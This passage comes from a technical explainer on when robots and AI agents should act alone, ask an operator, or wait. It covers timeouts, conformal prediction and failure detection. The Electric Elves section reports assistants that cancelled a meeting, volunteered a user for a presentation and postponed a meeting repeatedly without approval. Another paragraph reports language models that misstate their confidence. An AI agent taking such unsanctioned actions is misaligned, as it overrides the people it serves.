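If backing out costs 20 dollars, the threshold is 26 per cent in the side bay, where C is 7, and 75 per cent in the main aisle, where C is 61. If a wrong turn caused 400 dollars of permanent damage, the thresholds would fall to just under 2 per cent and about 15 per cent. Reversibility therefore has a much larger effect than a small improvement in the operator's accuracy. The calculation assumes that the robot notices at once when an attempt has failed, and that the failed attempt leaves everything as it was, which isn't true if the robot scrapes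 its load before backing out of a gap.

REVOIR fits this pattern. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let simulated users correct a wrong answer with little effort, the system often found that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction.

### Taking another look

The robot can also gather more information itself. This has a delay cost too, but the robot knows roughly how long it will take. Suppose another camera angle takes 30 seconds and lowers the robot's average chance of error from 10 to 4 per cent. In the main aisle, the delay costs 10 dollars and the expected loss from error is 16, for a total of 26. Acting at once costs 40 and asking costs 65, so the robot should look again. In the side bay, looking again costs 17 dollars in total and asking costs 11, so the robot should still ask.

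Each failed search makes the next one less likely to succeed. Wang and colleagues work this out for a software agent searching its records for a missing fact. In one example, there is a 60 per cent chance that the records contain the fact, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30 per cent chance of success. After one failure the next has a 21 per cent chance, and after four failures only 4 per cent, because each failure makes it less likely that the records contain the fact. How long the agent should search before asking depends on how many periods of delay would be as bad as interrupting the person. If the number is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately. If it is 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it is 8, after three. Once it has asked, it should keep searching whenever the person is unavailable, until five searches have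 failed. A robot that looks from new angles can use the same reasoning only if each look has an independent chance of detecting what is there, which isn't true if the camera lens is dirty.

More sensing also helps only if the robot can interpret what it senses. Pathak and Krishna let six vision-language models, which take in both pictures and text, read a summary of the robot arm's force data for a sixth of the penalty for a standard question. When the penalty for questions became high, reading the summary was the best choice for four of the six. It was a waste for the other two because one couldn't use the text at all and the other couldn't combine it with the camera images.

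### Predicting whether a person could answer

So far p_h has been a fixed number, but a picture that is hard for the robot may be just as hard for a person. *Optimization of Human Collaboration and Visual Scene Understanding in Robotic Operations* (Cai, 2020) measured this with photographs of a lion, a leopard, a cat and a tiger, covered with varying amounts of visual noise. Online workers gave 8,000 answers. At one fairly high noise level, they identified the lion 74 per cent of the time, while the robot's classifier was right half the time. If a mistake cost 400 dollars, an answer at that level would be worth about 98 dollars before subtracting the cost of asking. With less noise the robot did well enough alone, and with more noise people began to fail too.

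Cai then calculated the best plan for a robot with 2,000 sites to classify, 500 questions to ask, and enough energy to visit only some of the sites. Under that plan, the robot asked about images with a moderate amount of noise, no matter how much energy it took to reach the site. A robot that asked about the images it was least sure of would use many of its questions on pictures that nobody can make out.

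Cai and Mostofi (2016), in *Asking for Help with the Right Question by Predicting Human Visual Performance*, built this idea into a physical robot. They collected 3,000 images that each contained a person, including cluttered, distant and dark scenes. For each image, 50 online workers reported whether they could see the person. Cai and Mostofi then trained a neural network to predict the share who said they could. On images set aside for testing, its typical error was about 14 per cent of the true share, rising to about 22 per cent for images in which fewer than nine in ten workers reported seeing the person. Because every image contained a person, a worker who guessed "yes" was counted as correct, so these shares may overstate how well people did.

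A wheeled robot then stood at four campus crossroads, with a person somewhere along each path, and photographed every direction. It used its vision software's answer wherever the software was at least 90 per cent confident. For each remaining direction, if the network predicted at least a 90 per cent chance that a human would succeed, the robot asked an operator. Otherwise it drove closer for a better picture. It could ask only one question at each crossroads. The researchers compared it with a robot that lacked this prediction and asked about the doubtful image it was most confident about.

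| Crossroad | Average success, with prediction | Average success, without | Operator success, with prediction | Operator success, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.69 | no question needed | 0.07 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.12 |

At the fourth crossroad, both methods led to the same decisions. In a larger simulation with 15 campus photographs and five questions, people found the person in 98 per cent of cases when the robot chose its questions by prediction and 58 per cent when it didn't. The differences are large, but only three of the physical trials could show any difference, and each involved three or four photographs.

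Cai and Mostofi also included no penalty for waiting. Their robot tried to save driving energy, and the only drawback of asking was that it used up one of a limited number of questions. Their prediction still fits the rule if p_h is the operator's chance of error on the particular image. If the robot has a 25 per cent chance of error and the operator has a 30 per cent chance on the same image, the robot shouldn't ask, even in the side bay. Jiang and colleagues used a related forecast for Spot, training its alert rule to predict how much new ground the robot would explore after a person intervened and how much it would explore alone. They tested the complete rule, so the improvement they found can't be attributed to this forecast alone.

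### How well the assumptions hold

Like the calculation for blocked exits, the rule is based only on average losses and leaves out people's dislike of rare, large ones. *Respect Your Emotion* (Jiang and Wang, 2019) simulated ten robots that searched for objects with help from one operator who never erred. Each robot was right 70 per cent of the time, and the penalty for a mistake was 30 units, so an answer saved 9 units on average. The penalty for getting help was 1.5 units for the first robot in line, 3 for the second, and so on. Only the first five places therefore reduce the average loss. When the robots used a model of human regret instead, seven were waiting at one point. The same theory predicts that people will gamble when a mistake is likely and the penalty for help is nearly as large as the penalty for the mistake, so it doesn't always favour asking.

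Jiang and Wang took the settings for their regret model from a single test subject. A company that wants cautious robots has to decide whose caution they should copy. One practical way to set the level of caution is to ask managers how much they would pay for an answer. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* lists this "buying price" and the rise in expected utility as the two standard measures of information's value for people who are not neutral about risk.

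The rule works only if the software follows it, and a language model may not. Pathak and Krishna told six models the penalty for asking a question and raised it from 1 to 10, where asking no longer made sense. Several models asked nearly every time at every penalty, and another asked in only 19 to 29 per cent of cases, even when the penalty was low. In one version, they gave the models the exact threshold, and one model reported 100 per cent confidence every time, so it asked least when it most needed help. These were fairly small open models, and larger ones may do better. But an engineer can avoid the problem by computing p* in ordinary code, using error rates from tests instead of the confidence the model reports.

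The formula also assumes that the robot waits until it gets an answer. With the accelerating cost and exponential response times, one question in twenty goes unanswered for more than nine minutes. By then the delay has cost 99 dollars, while acting at the start would have risked only 40 dollars. If the robot can give up at the right moment, asking costs less on average, so it should ask at a lower chance of error than 7.25 per cent.

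## How long to wait before acting or asking someone else

A robot that asks a question also needs a timeout, after which it stops waiting and does something else. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes a system that went wrong without a timeout and went wrong again after one was added. The system, called the Electric Elves, consisted of software assistants, not robots, and ten people in a research group at the University of Southern California used it from June to December 2000. Its delays still left people standing in a meeting room, waiting for colleagues who might not come.

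Each user had an assistant called Friday, which had to judge whether its user would reach a meeting on time. Friday could ask the user, announce that the user was or wasn't coming, or postpone the meeting. An early version learned from its user's past choices when to ask, but once it had asked, it waited indefinitely. If the user didn't answer, everyone else turned up without having heard from Friday.

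The researchers then added a fixed timeout of five minutes, after which Friday decided alone. This helped, but the agents still had some dramatic failures once they ran day and night. When one user didn't answer in time, his Friday wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another Friday timed out and volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because the rule it had learned didn't account for the nuisance to everybody else.

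The project set out to study how software agents coordinate as a team. According to its members' retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), they hadn't anticipated several questions, including how much an agent should decide for itself.

### Planning for no answer

Scerri and colleagues concluded that before an agent asks a human for a decision, it should plan what to do if the human doesn't answer. They call this plan a transfer-of-control strategy and write it as a string of letters. H means the human controls the decision, and A means the agent makes it. H(5)A gives the human five minutes before the agent decides, while H alone means waiting indefinitely. D is an action that gains time but has a drawback, such as postponing a meeting by 15 minutes. In the strategy HDHA, the agent asks, gains time, keeps waiting for the human, and finally decides by itself.

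To compare strategies, they calculate the expected utility of each. For "human, then agent" with a timeout of τ minutes, the equation is:

EU(τ) = ∫₀^τ f(t) × (Q_H − W(t)) dt + S(τ) × (Q_A − W(τ))

Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's decision and the agent's, and W(t) is the delay cost. The function f(t) is the probability density of an answer at time t, and S(τ) is the probability that no answer has come by the timeout τ. The integral covers the cases where the human answers in time, each with its own delay cost. The last term covers the cases where the agent has to decide, with the delay cost of the whole wait. The original equation also lets Q_H and Q_A change over time.

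In calculations using rough figures for the Electric Elves, the best strategy depended on where the user was and how important the meeting was. For a small meeting with the user in the office, the expected utility was 14.8 for deciding at once, 41.9 for asking with a well-chosen timeout, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting in which an absent user had only a passive part, deciding at once and asking with a timeout both scored 14.6. The penalty for waiting indefinitely depends heavily on the researchers' assumption that the harm from delay grows exponentially.

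The model also explains the cancelled research meeting. A five-minute timeout works well when the agent's decision is nearly as good as the user's, but very badly when the user's decision is ten times better.

### The stopping condition

Scerri and colleagues mention in a footnote that one can find the best timeout by differentiating the expected utility and setting the result to zero. If Q_H and Q_A are constant, the terms containing W(τ) cancel, which leaves:

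EU′(τ) = f(τ) × (Q_H − Q_A) − S(τ) × W′(τ)

Here W′(τ) is the delay cost per minute at time τ. Dividing by S(τ) turns f(τ) into f(τ)/S(τ), which is the answer rate, the chance per minute that a pending question is answered, given that it has not been answered yet. The robot should therefore keep waiting as long as:

answer rate × gain from a human decision > current delay cost per minute

Under the one-step rule, the operator's answer is worth 36 dollars to the robot with the chilled goods. If the operator answers at a constant rate, with a mean response time of three minutes, that rate is one third per minute, so waiting is worth 12 dollars a minute. If the delay cost accelerates as W(t) = 2t + t², it grows at 2 + 2t dollars a minute. That reaches 12 dollars a minute after five minutes, so the best timeout is five minutes.

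| Timeout | Chance of no answer by then | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 51% | $29.00 |
| 4 minutes | 26% | $25.84 |
| 5 minutes | 19% | $25.60 |
| 7 minutes | 10% | $26.09 |
| 10 minutes | 4% | $27.29 |
| None | 0% | $29.00 |

A two-minute timeout is so short that it is little better than having none. But any timeout between four and seven minutes costs at most 50 cents more than the best choice, so a site doesn't need to know its answer rate precisely.

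If the robot uses the best timeout for each case, the chance of error above which it should ask falls from 7.25 per cent to about 4.1 per cent. At a 6 per cent chance of error, for example, asking with a timeout of two minutes and 20 seconds costs about 20.70 dollars, while acting at once costs 24 dollars.

The right timeout depends heavily on the stakes. If a wrong turn cost 4,000 dollars instead of 400, waiting would be worth 120 dollars a minute, and the robot should wait for up to 59 minutes. The robot should also wait less time for a slower operator. If answers took 12 minutes on average instead of three, waiting would be worth only 3 dollars a minute, and after 30 seconds the delay would cost more than that. A wait that short isn't worth the 1 dollar it costs to ask, so the robot should act without asking.

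If the delay cost per minute and the answer rate are constant, a robot that was right to start waiting should never give up. In the side bay, where delay costs 2 dollars a minute, waiting is worth 12 dollars a minute at the start and still worth 12 after an hour, because the hour is lost whatever the robot does next and the expected remaining wait is still three minutes. In the main aisle, where delay costs 20 dollars a minute, the robot shouldn't start waiting at all. Scerri and colleagues prove more generally that an agent that has handed over a decision should never take it back if the delay cost doesn't accelerate and the answer rate stays constant. A large total delay cost isn't enough to justify a timeout; the cost per minute has to rise or the answer rate has to fall during the wait.

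A deadline is the extreme case. If a robot is carrying food that must be thrown away after a certain time, the robot should stop waiting while it still has time to deliver it.

The stopping condition accounts only for the next moment, so it can make a robot stop waiting too soon. An operator may need 30 seconds to open the camera view. The answer rate is zero during that time, so a robot that followed the condition would give up immediately. The same problem arises just before a new shift comes on duty. When the answer rate is likely to rise, the engineer has to compare the total expected cost of different timeouts, as in the table.

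The robot's own judgment can also change during the wait. If another robot drives past and provides a better view of the gap, Q_A goes up, and any expected improvement per minute is a further reason to wait. If changes in the scene are making its information outdated, the robot should act sooner.

### Buying time

A D action returns the delay cost to the lower rate it had earlier. In the model, postponing a meeting by 15 minutes just before it starts means that the next few minutes of indecision add only as much delay cost as they would have well before the meeting. A robot might do this by having the fleet software send other traffic down another aisle, or by moving to a state where waiting does less harm.

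Suppose the robot with the chilled goods reaches its five-minute timeout, and diverting the traffic would return the delay cost to its starting rate of 2 dollars a minute. Acting now has an expected cost of 40 dollars. After a diversion, waiting up to five more minutes for an answer would cost 24.60 dollars on average, so the diversion is worth up to 15.40 dollars.

Buying time helps most when the chance of an answer is neither very low nor very high. Extra minutes don't help if the operator has gone home, and they aren't needed if the operator is about to reply. Scerri and colleagues also prove that no fixed number of D actions is best in all circumstances. The third postponement of a meeting annoys people more than the first, and the software that replaced the early version of Friday never postponed a meeting more than three times.

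That software used a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning a sequence of actions whose results are uncertain, to work out in advance what Friday should do in each of about 2,800 situations. When the researchers varied the penalty for rescheduling, Friday asked in the most situations when the penalty was moderate. If the penalty is low, a wrong postponement does little harm, so Friday can decide alone. If it is very high, Friday can be confident that it shouldn't postpone. In between, it is unsure, so it asks more. Friday also asked most when the penalty for keeping colleagues waiting was moderate, but for a different reason. When that penalty was very high, Friday acted on its own poor judgment because it couldn't risk a slow reply.

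These results are counts of situations in a plan, not of how often those situations arise in an office, but they are still relevant to how a company tunes its robots. Raising the penalty for a disruptive action may at first increase the number of questions and then reduce it, so an engineer who tries only two settings could misjudge the direction of the effect.

Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers to see whether complicated strategies matter outside one office. The best strategy transferred control more than once in 70 per cent of cases. When the harm from delay grew very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable person and leave it with them. When it grew fast, the agent did best by giving that person a brief chance to decide and then acting itself. Longer strategies were most common between these extremes.

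### Results in the office, and what users could forbid

Over seven months, the Friday agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, and the agents usually decided on at least half of those delays by themselves. After the software was changed, the agents never repeated the early version's serious mistakes. Their remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking a few minutes too soon. There was no control group, and the researchers don't claim the decisions were optimal. Some users adapted to their agents by arriving a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late.

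A simple timeout was good enough for choosing who would give the next research presentation, because the cost of waiting and the pattern of replies hardly changed from week to week. The researchers replaced the planning software with three lines of code that waited and then decided, and tested them on the records of three past auctions for the presenter's slot. The planner had closed the auctions with 25, 14 and 29 per cent of the time remaining, and the simpler code would have closed them with 26, 20 and 23 per cent remaining. A robot that always asks the same kind of question in the same kind of place may not need anything more complex.

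Users could also overrule the calculations by forbidding or requiring certain actions and situations. Some users forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime. Others required it to ask them whenever they were in their office at meeting time, because they knew they would always answer. The software applied prohibitions first and requirements second, then maximised expected utility within those limits. Ten constraints collected from all the users ruled out 1,180 of 2,760 possible situations, which left Friday many decisions to make.

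A warehouse manager could use the same method to stop a robot from ever pushing past an obstacle by itself. But this rule removes the agent's step from "human, then agent", so unless the manager also specifies a fallback action, the robot will wait indefinitely, as the first Fridays did.

### What a long silence means

A constant answer rate simplifies the calculation, and Wang and colleagues also assume one in their model of software agents. Scerri and colleagues considered it reasonable for people moving around an office. But they estimated an average response time of five minutes for users at their workstations and an hour for users reached on a Palm handheld. If an agent thinks its user is equally likely to be in either group, the expected answer rate starts at about 11 per cent a minute and falls to about 4 per cent after ten minutes of silence, because someone at a workstation would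 probably have replied by then.

The robot in the side bay has a similar reason to stop waiting. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the operator has left the desk and will never answer. Otherwise, the operator answers at a rate of one third per minute.

| Silence so far | Chance that the operator is there | Value of waiting another minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 90% | $10.80 |
| 5 minutes | 63% | $7.60 |
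| 10 minutes | 24% | $2.90 |
| 15 minutes | 6% | $0.70 |

At 2 dollars a minute, the robot should stop waiting after about 11 and a half minutes, whereas before it should have waited forever. With the accelerating delay cost, the best timeout falls from five minutes to just under three and a half.

A company can measure how the answer rate changes by calculating, for each minute after the robot asks, the share of still-open questions that people answer in that minute. If people answer 40 out of 100 questions in the first minute and 15 of the remaining 60 in the next, the rate has fallen from 40 to 25 per cent. The count has to include questions that nobody ever answered, because a log of only answered questions makes operators look more responsive than they are.

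The log should also separate the wait for a reply from the time the help takes. *LabApprentice* (2026), a study of robots in a chemistry laboratory, records how long each run waited for the operator, but this includes the time the operator spent helping, which the study didn't measure separately. The total is useful for planning a day's work, but an answer rate calculated from it would be too low.

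### Trying again, asking someone else or acting

What the robot should do at the timeout depends on why nobody has answered. If the message may have been lost, sending it again can restore the answer rate. If the 10 per cent in the table is the chance of a lost message rather than an absent operator, a second message after five minutes of silence, with the same chance of getting through, would raise the value of waiting from 7.60 to about 11.60 dollars a minute. If the operator has left the desk, another message to the same screen won't help, and the robot should try a different person or channel. A read receipt would help the robot tell these cases apart.

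An operator may also have read the question and been unable to answer it, in which case repeating it word for word is a poor choice. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) looks at whether people can act on a robot's request with the information they have, and cites an experiment in which the way the robot asked affected people's willingness to help. On its second attempt, the robot might therefore add a photograph from another angle, or replace an open question with a choice between two routes.

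If a second operator is free, the robot can ask both operators at once instead of waiting for the timeout. In the side bay, asking one operator costs 11 dollars. Asking two at once costs 9 dollars: 2 for the questions, 3 for the shorter wait and 4 for the chance of a wrong answer. Scerri and colleagues left simultaneous requests out of their model. The saving disappears if the second operator's attention is worth more to another waiting robot.

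When the answer rate has dropped sharply and the possible loss is modest, the natural last step is for the robot to act alone, but this isn't always allowed. In *LabApprentice*, only the operator may move the cable of a measuring instrument, so the robot must not move it, however long it has waited.

### Robots that wait for a lift

CoBot is a robot with no arms, so it can't press the buttons of a lift. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building* (Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, 2012) describes two weeks in which people in an office building sent it on errands. It completed 140 tasks in 9 hours and 13 minutes, including 62 minutes waiting for help with the lift and 78 minutes waiting for the people it was serving. The waiting averaged one minute per task but took up a quarter of the robot's working time.

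If nobody helped within five minutes, CoBot emailed the research group. If nobody pressed a button to confirm the end of a task, CoBot marked it as complete and moved on. Moving on is sensible after delivering a spoken message, but riskier when a parcel is still in the basket. The emails were seldom necessary, and *The 1,000-km Challenge* (Biswas and Veloso, 2016) also describes them as rare over more than 1,000 kilometres of travel by four CoBots.

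CoBot can email a remote person for help or go and find someone. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks* (Rosenthal and Veloso, 2012), the robot waits by the lift for a while and then drives to an office to ask for help. It chooses the office by weighing the distance, the chance that the occupant is in and willing to help, and how often it has asked that person before. If the occupant refuses or doesn't respond, it picks another office.

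Rosenthal and Veloso first tried to set the waiting time by assuming that people arrive at the lift at a constant average rate. Under this model, the robot never left, because a wait that is worthwhile at the start stays worthwhile if neither the arrival rate nor the cost per minute changes.

They used the ski-rental problem instead, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must choose between renting skis each day and buying them. The skier can rent until the rent adds up to the purchase price, and then buy. Similarly, CoBot waits for as long as it would take to fetch someone, and then goes. If fetching someone takes three minutes, CoBot spends at most six minutes, twice as long as if it had gone immediately.

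This rule needs no estimate of the answer rate, but ignoring a known rate can be expensive. In the main aisle, the robot with the chilled goods would wait up to 1.8 minutes for an answer, because by then the delay would have cost 36 dollars, the extra loss it expects from acting alone. With an answer rate of one third per minute, this plan costs about 52 dollars, compared with 40 for acting at once.

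In simulations, Rosenthal and Veloso compared their method, which combined waiting with visiting offices, with a robot that only waited and a robot that went straight to the offices. People used the lift every five minutes on one floor and every ten on another, so the robot that only waited took about that long to get help. The robot that went straight to the offices nearly always found help in under three minutes. The combined method was faster than only waiting but slower than going straight to the offices. It made half as many office visits as the robot that went straight there on the busier floor, and a fifth fewer on the quieter one.

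The trials on the physical robot are harder to interpret. A CoBot that only waited completed 66 tasks involving the lift, with an average wait of one minute, because curious people were following it around. When the researchers later tested the combined method, the novelty had worn off, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving the lift. That figure excludes the trip to an office and back, so it doesn't show how long CoBot took to get help. *Transparency in Robot Autonomy* (Veloso, 2017) puts the average saving at four minutes per task compared with waiting only at the lift. The saving would be much smaller in a building where someone comes along every minute.

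Rosenthal and Veloso also surveyed 50 people about when they would be willing to help. How recently and how often the robot had asked them significantly affected their willingness, so each retry can lower the chance that the next one succeeds. After leaving their office to help at the lift, 69 per cent said they would help again within eight hours if nobody else had been there, but only 47 per cent would if someone else had turned up who could have pressed the button. A robot that leaves the lift too early may therefore interrupt someone unnecessarily and have fewer people to ask later that day.

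## How a robot estimates that it is about to fail

In every example so far, the robot knew its chance of error, p. A real robot has to estimate p, unless it has learned directly from past cases when to hand over a decision. A bad estimate can fall on the wrong side of the threshold and lead the robot to make the wrong choice between asking and acting. The reason for the robot's doubt determines what it should ask and whether asking can help.

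### Unclear instructions, uncertain perception and failing motions

Suppose someone tells the robot with the chilled goods to take them to "the loading bay", but the building has two. No camera can show which one the person meant, so the robot needs a short answer from that person. A remote operator may know no more than the robot does.

Suppose the robot knows the destination but can't tell whether the gap beside the object is wide enough. The uncertainty is in its perception, so another camera angle may resolve it. If not, the robot can send the picture to an operator.

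Finally, the robot may have understood the order and judged the gap correctly, but its wheels start to slip halfway through the turn. There may be no time to ask a question, so the robot should stop or back up first.

A single figure for p hides these differences. An operator who learns only that the robot has a 10 per cent chance of error doesn't know whether to name a bay, look at a picture or take over the controls.

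### Conformal prediction

A kitchen robot is told to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for such cases. A language model reads the instruction and a text description of the scene, then writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model is then asked which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter is its confidence in that option.

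Language models are often confident and wrong, so 1 minus the confidence is a poor estimate of p, the probability of failure. KnowNo instead uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any confidence score, even a bad one, into a set of options that contains the right option with a chosen probability. The method needs a calibration set of past scenes in which people have marked the right option.

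Suppose the warehouse's engineers have nine marked scenes and want the set to contain the right option at least 80 per cent of the time. In those scenes, the model's confidence in the right option was 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.10. The method has four steps:

1. Subtract each confidence from 1. This gives nine scores from 0.05 to 0.90, and a high score means that the model preferred a wrong option or was unsure.
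2. Add one to the number of scenes and multiply by the target, which gives 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest score is 0.65.
3. In a new scene, keep every option in which the model's confidence is at least 1 − 0.65 = 0.35.
4. Act if exactly one option is left. Otherwise, ask a person to choose.

With N scenes and a permitted error rate ε, the cut-off q is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

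The method works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking. The chance that its score is no higher than the eighth-smallest of the nine is therefore at least 8 in 10, and whenever that happens, the right option stays in the set. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but a poor model makes the sets larger, so the robot asks more often.

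Suppose that in a new scene the model has a confidence of 0.88 in passing the object on the left, 0.11 in passing it on the right and 0.01 in turning back. With the 80 per cent target, the robot keeps only the first option, so it acts. With a 90 per cent target, the cut-off moves to the ninth score, 0.90. The robot then keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.10, and asks whether to go left or right. With a 95 per cent target, the cut-off would be the tenth-smallest of nine scores, which doesn't exist, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time. The engineers would need at least 19 scenes to set a cut-off for that target.

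### What the guarantee covers

Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 scenes. They guarantee that, with 99 per cent probability, the calibration set is good enough for the robot to complete at least the target share of new tasks, counting both those where it acts alone and those where it asks. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest confidence at any step, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task.

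This holds only if the new scenes come from the same distribution as the calibration scenes, the person always picks the right option when it is in the set, and the robot can carry out whatever step it chooses. In experiments in simulation and on real robots, KnowNo needed 10 to 24 per cent less help than the comparison methods.

The guarantee is an average over many scenes, so it doesn't give the value of p in any one of them. Suppose the target is 90 per cent and the robot acts alone in half of all scenes. If the right option is always in the set when the robot asks, then all the errors fall in the scenes where it acts alone, and it can be wrong in 20 per cent of them. In the main aisle, where the threshold is 16.25 per cent, an engineer who assumed p was 10 per cent in those scenes would let the robot act when it should ask.

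The method also ignores both the loss from a mistake and the cost of waiting, so the robot makes the same choice wherever it is. Suppose the confidence of 0.88 in the left turn is accurate, so that p is 12 per cent. Acting then has an expected cost of 48 dollars, while asking costs 11 dollars in the side bay and 65 in the main aisle. The robot should therefore ask in the side bay and act in the main aisle, but it acts in both places with the 80 per cent target and asks in both with the 90 per cent target. A company can set a different target for each place, but it still has to work out the expected costs to choose the targets well.

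### Acting, clarifying or retraining

KnowNo assumes that the robot can do whatever the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops this assumption. The robot arm first generates ten possible motions. A learned simulator predicts the outcome of each, and a vision-language model describes the outcomes in words, such as "the robot puts the cup in the left bin". The software merges identical descriptions, adds "none of the above", and uses conformal prediction to decide which options to keep.

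What the robot does next depends on what is left in the set:

- If there is one motion, it carries it out.
- If there are several options, it asks the user to clarify the instruction.
- If there is only "none of the above", it asks a person to steer the arm by hand, and later uses the recording to train a small network that corrects its motions.

The second response, a clarification, takes a person only a sentence, while the third, a correction, requires someone at the controls. The rule can still select the wrong one. If the set contains one motion and "none of the above", the robot asks about the instruction, even though the problem may be that it can't do the task.

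Yuan and colleagues tested the system in simulation and on a physical Franka arm, which put a cup into one of two bins or a block into one of two holes. They calibrated the system on 80 scenes with a target of 85 per cent. For the cup task, they gave it 20 ambiguous instructions, such as "move the cup to a bin".

| System | Succeeded | Rightly asked for help | Asked needlessly | Acted wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
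| Without calibration | 10 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| With calibration and clarifying questions | 13 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| The same, after retraining | 16 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Calibration and asking for help together cut the arm's wrong actions from eight to two. Retraining then raised the number of successes, but the arm stopped asking for help and its wrong actions rose to four. With only 20 trials, this increase could be chance, but it is a reason to recheck the error rate after each round of training, even when the success rate has gone up.

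The system also needed less manual correction than two alternatives. In the cup task, people intervened in about 6 per cent of time steps, compared with 10 per cent when a person watched and decided when to step in, and 16 per cent when the robot asked because several copies of its control network disagreed. But Yuan and colleagues counted each clarifying question as a single time step, which is reasonable if the user is standing beside the arm but not if an answer takes three minutes.

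### Detecting a failure during the motion

Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The robot may start a task well and fail halfway, so engineers add a failure detector. This smaller program computes a failure score several times a second and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Some detectors compute the score from the model's internal activations, and others use the camera images.

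Engineers often set the threshold with conformal prediction too. They record successful runs and choose a threshold that a new successful run should stay below with, say, 85 per cent probability. This limits false alarms to about 15 per cent of successful runs, but it doesn't guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a detector on runs marked only as successes or failures, with no record of when each failure began. Their training method pushes the highest score in a failed run above the highest score in a successful one, then finds the sharpest jump in the failed run's score and pushes the scores after the jump above those before it. The detector's balanced accuracy was between 0.91 and 0.97 on a physical xArm 6, whose control model failed in more than a third of its runs, and between 0.71 and 0.89 in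 simulation. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failed runs that set off an alarm and the share of successful runs that don't, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 0.5.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with two parts. One checks the current image for signs of failure, and the other predicts where the robot's next few movements will lead and scores the predicted result. Either part can raise an alarm. In one simulated test, the system caught 62 of 75 failures by a model named OpenVLA but raised false alarms in 21 of 75 successful runs. With another model, π0, it caught 51 of 60 failures, with 3 false alarms in 90 runs.

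False alarms interrupted 21 of the successful runs, or 28 per cent, although the engineers had set a limit of 15 per cent. That limit applied to each part of the detector separately, and each came fairly close to it, with 13 and 14 false alarms. But the two parts often raised false alarms in different runs, so together they interrupted more runs than either did alone. When a robot has a second detector, the limit should therefore apply to the combined alarm.

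On physical robots, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.80 for picking up cubes and 0.90 for stacking plates, in 40 test runs per task. The alarms did not change what the robots did, so these trials measure only detection, not how many failures a person could have prevented.

### Warning time

The warning time is the time between the alarm and the failure. If the operator takes longer than this to respond, the answer comes too late to prevent the failure.

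Balanced accuracy doesn't measure how early or late an alarm comes. Liu and colleagues had a language model mark roughly when each simulated failure began, and compared ReAP with other detectors. With OpenVLA, FIPER had the highest balanced accuracy, at 0.81 against 0.77 for ReAP. But FIPER's alarms came, on average, 49 per cent of the run's length after the failure had begun. A failed run lasted 535 frames, or about 27 seconds at the usual 20 frames a second, so FIPER was about 13 seconds late. ReAP's alarms came before the failure, on average about 2.2 seconds before with OpenVLA and 1.2 seconds before with π0.

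Two seconds is plenty of time for a program to react, but very little for a person. If an operator answers at an average rate of once every three minutes, the chance of an answer within 2.2 seconds is about 1 per cent. In the trial by Jiang and colleagues, the people supervising Spot were already at a screen, and they still needed 14 seconds on average to get the robot going again.

In short tasks, better failure detectors usually can't give a remote operator enough time to step in, because even an alarm at the start of the task would come too late. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 399 runs of eight tabletop tasks on a physical Kinova arm, of which 254 failed. More than half of the failures were bad grasps, which began an average of 4.7 seconds into the task. Every type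 of failure began within 8.3 seconds on average.

In such tasks, the robot should stop first and ask afterwards. The warning then only has to come early enough for the robot to stop safely, and once it has stopped, waiting for an answer is no worse than any other wait. Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated part of this. Their detector's alarm paused a physical arm that was about to miss a toy mushroom, and after a small correction, the arm picked it up. They did not measure how often this works. Stopping also doesn't help if the load is already tipping.

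Their detector also predicts the type of failure, such as a bad grasp or the wrong object, which could help the robot choose between retrying, stopping and calling a person. In simulated tasks that were new to it, its top three predictions included the right type 56 to 60 per cent of the time. Always naming the three most common types would have included the right one about 40 per cent of the time.

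Some failures can no longer be prevented by the time any detector could react. In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) saved the state of a simulated robot arm every few steps and restarted it many times from each saved state to find the last moment from which it still had at least a 50 per cent chance of finishing the task in the time left. Of 66 failed runs, only 14 contained such a moment if the arm carried on as before. The number rose to 34 when the arm could also use a scripted recovery, in which it froze, let go of any object it was holding, and moved back. In other conditions, the same script made recovery less likely. The value of an alarm therefore depends on what the robot can do in response, though a person might have rescued more runs than the script did.

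### What an alarm says about p

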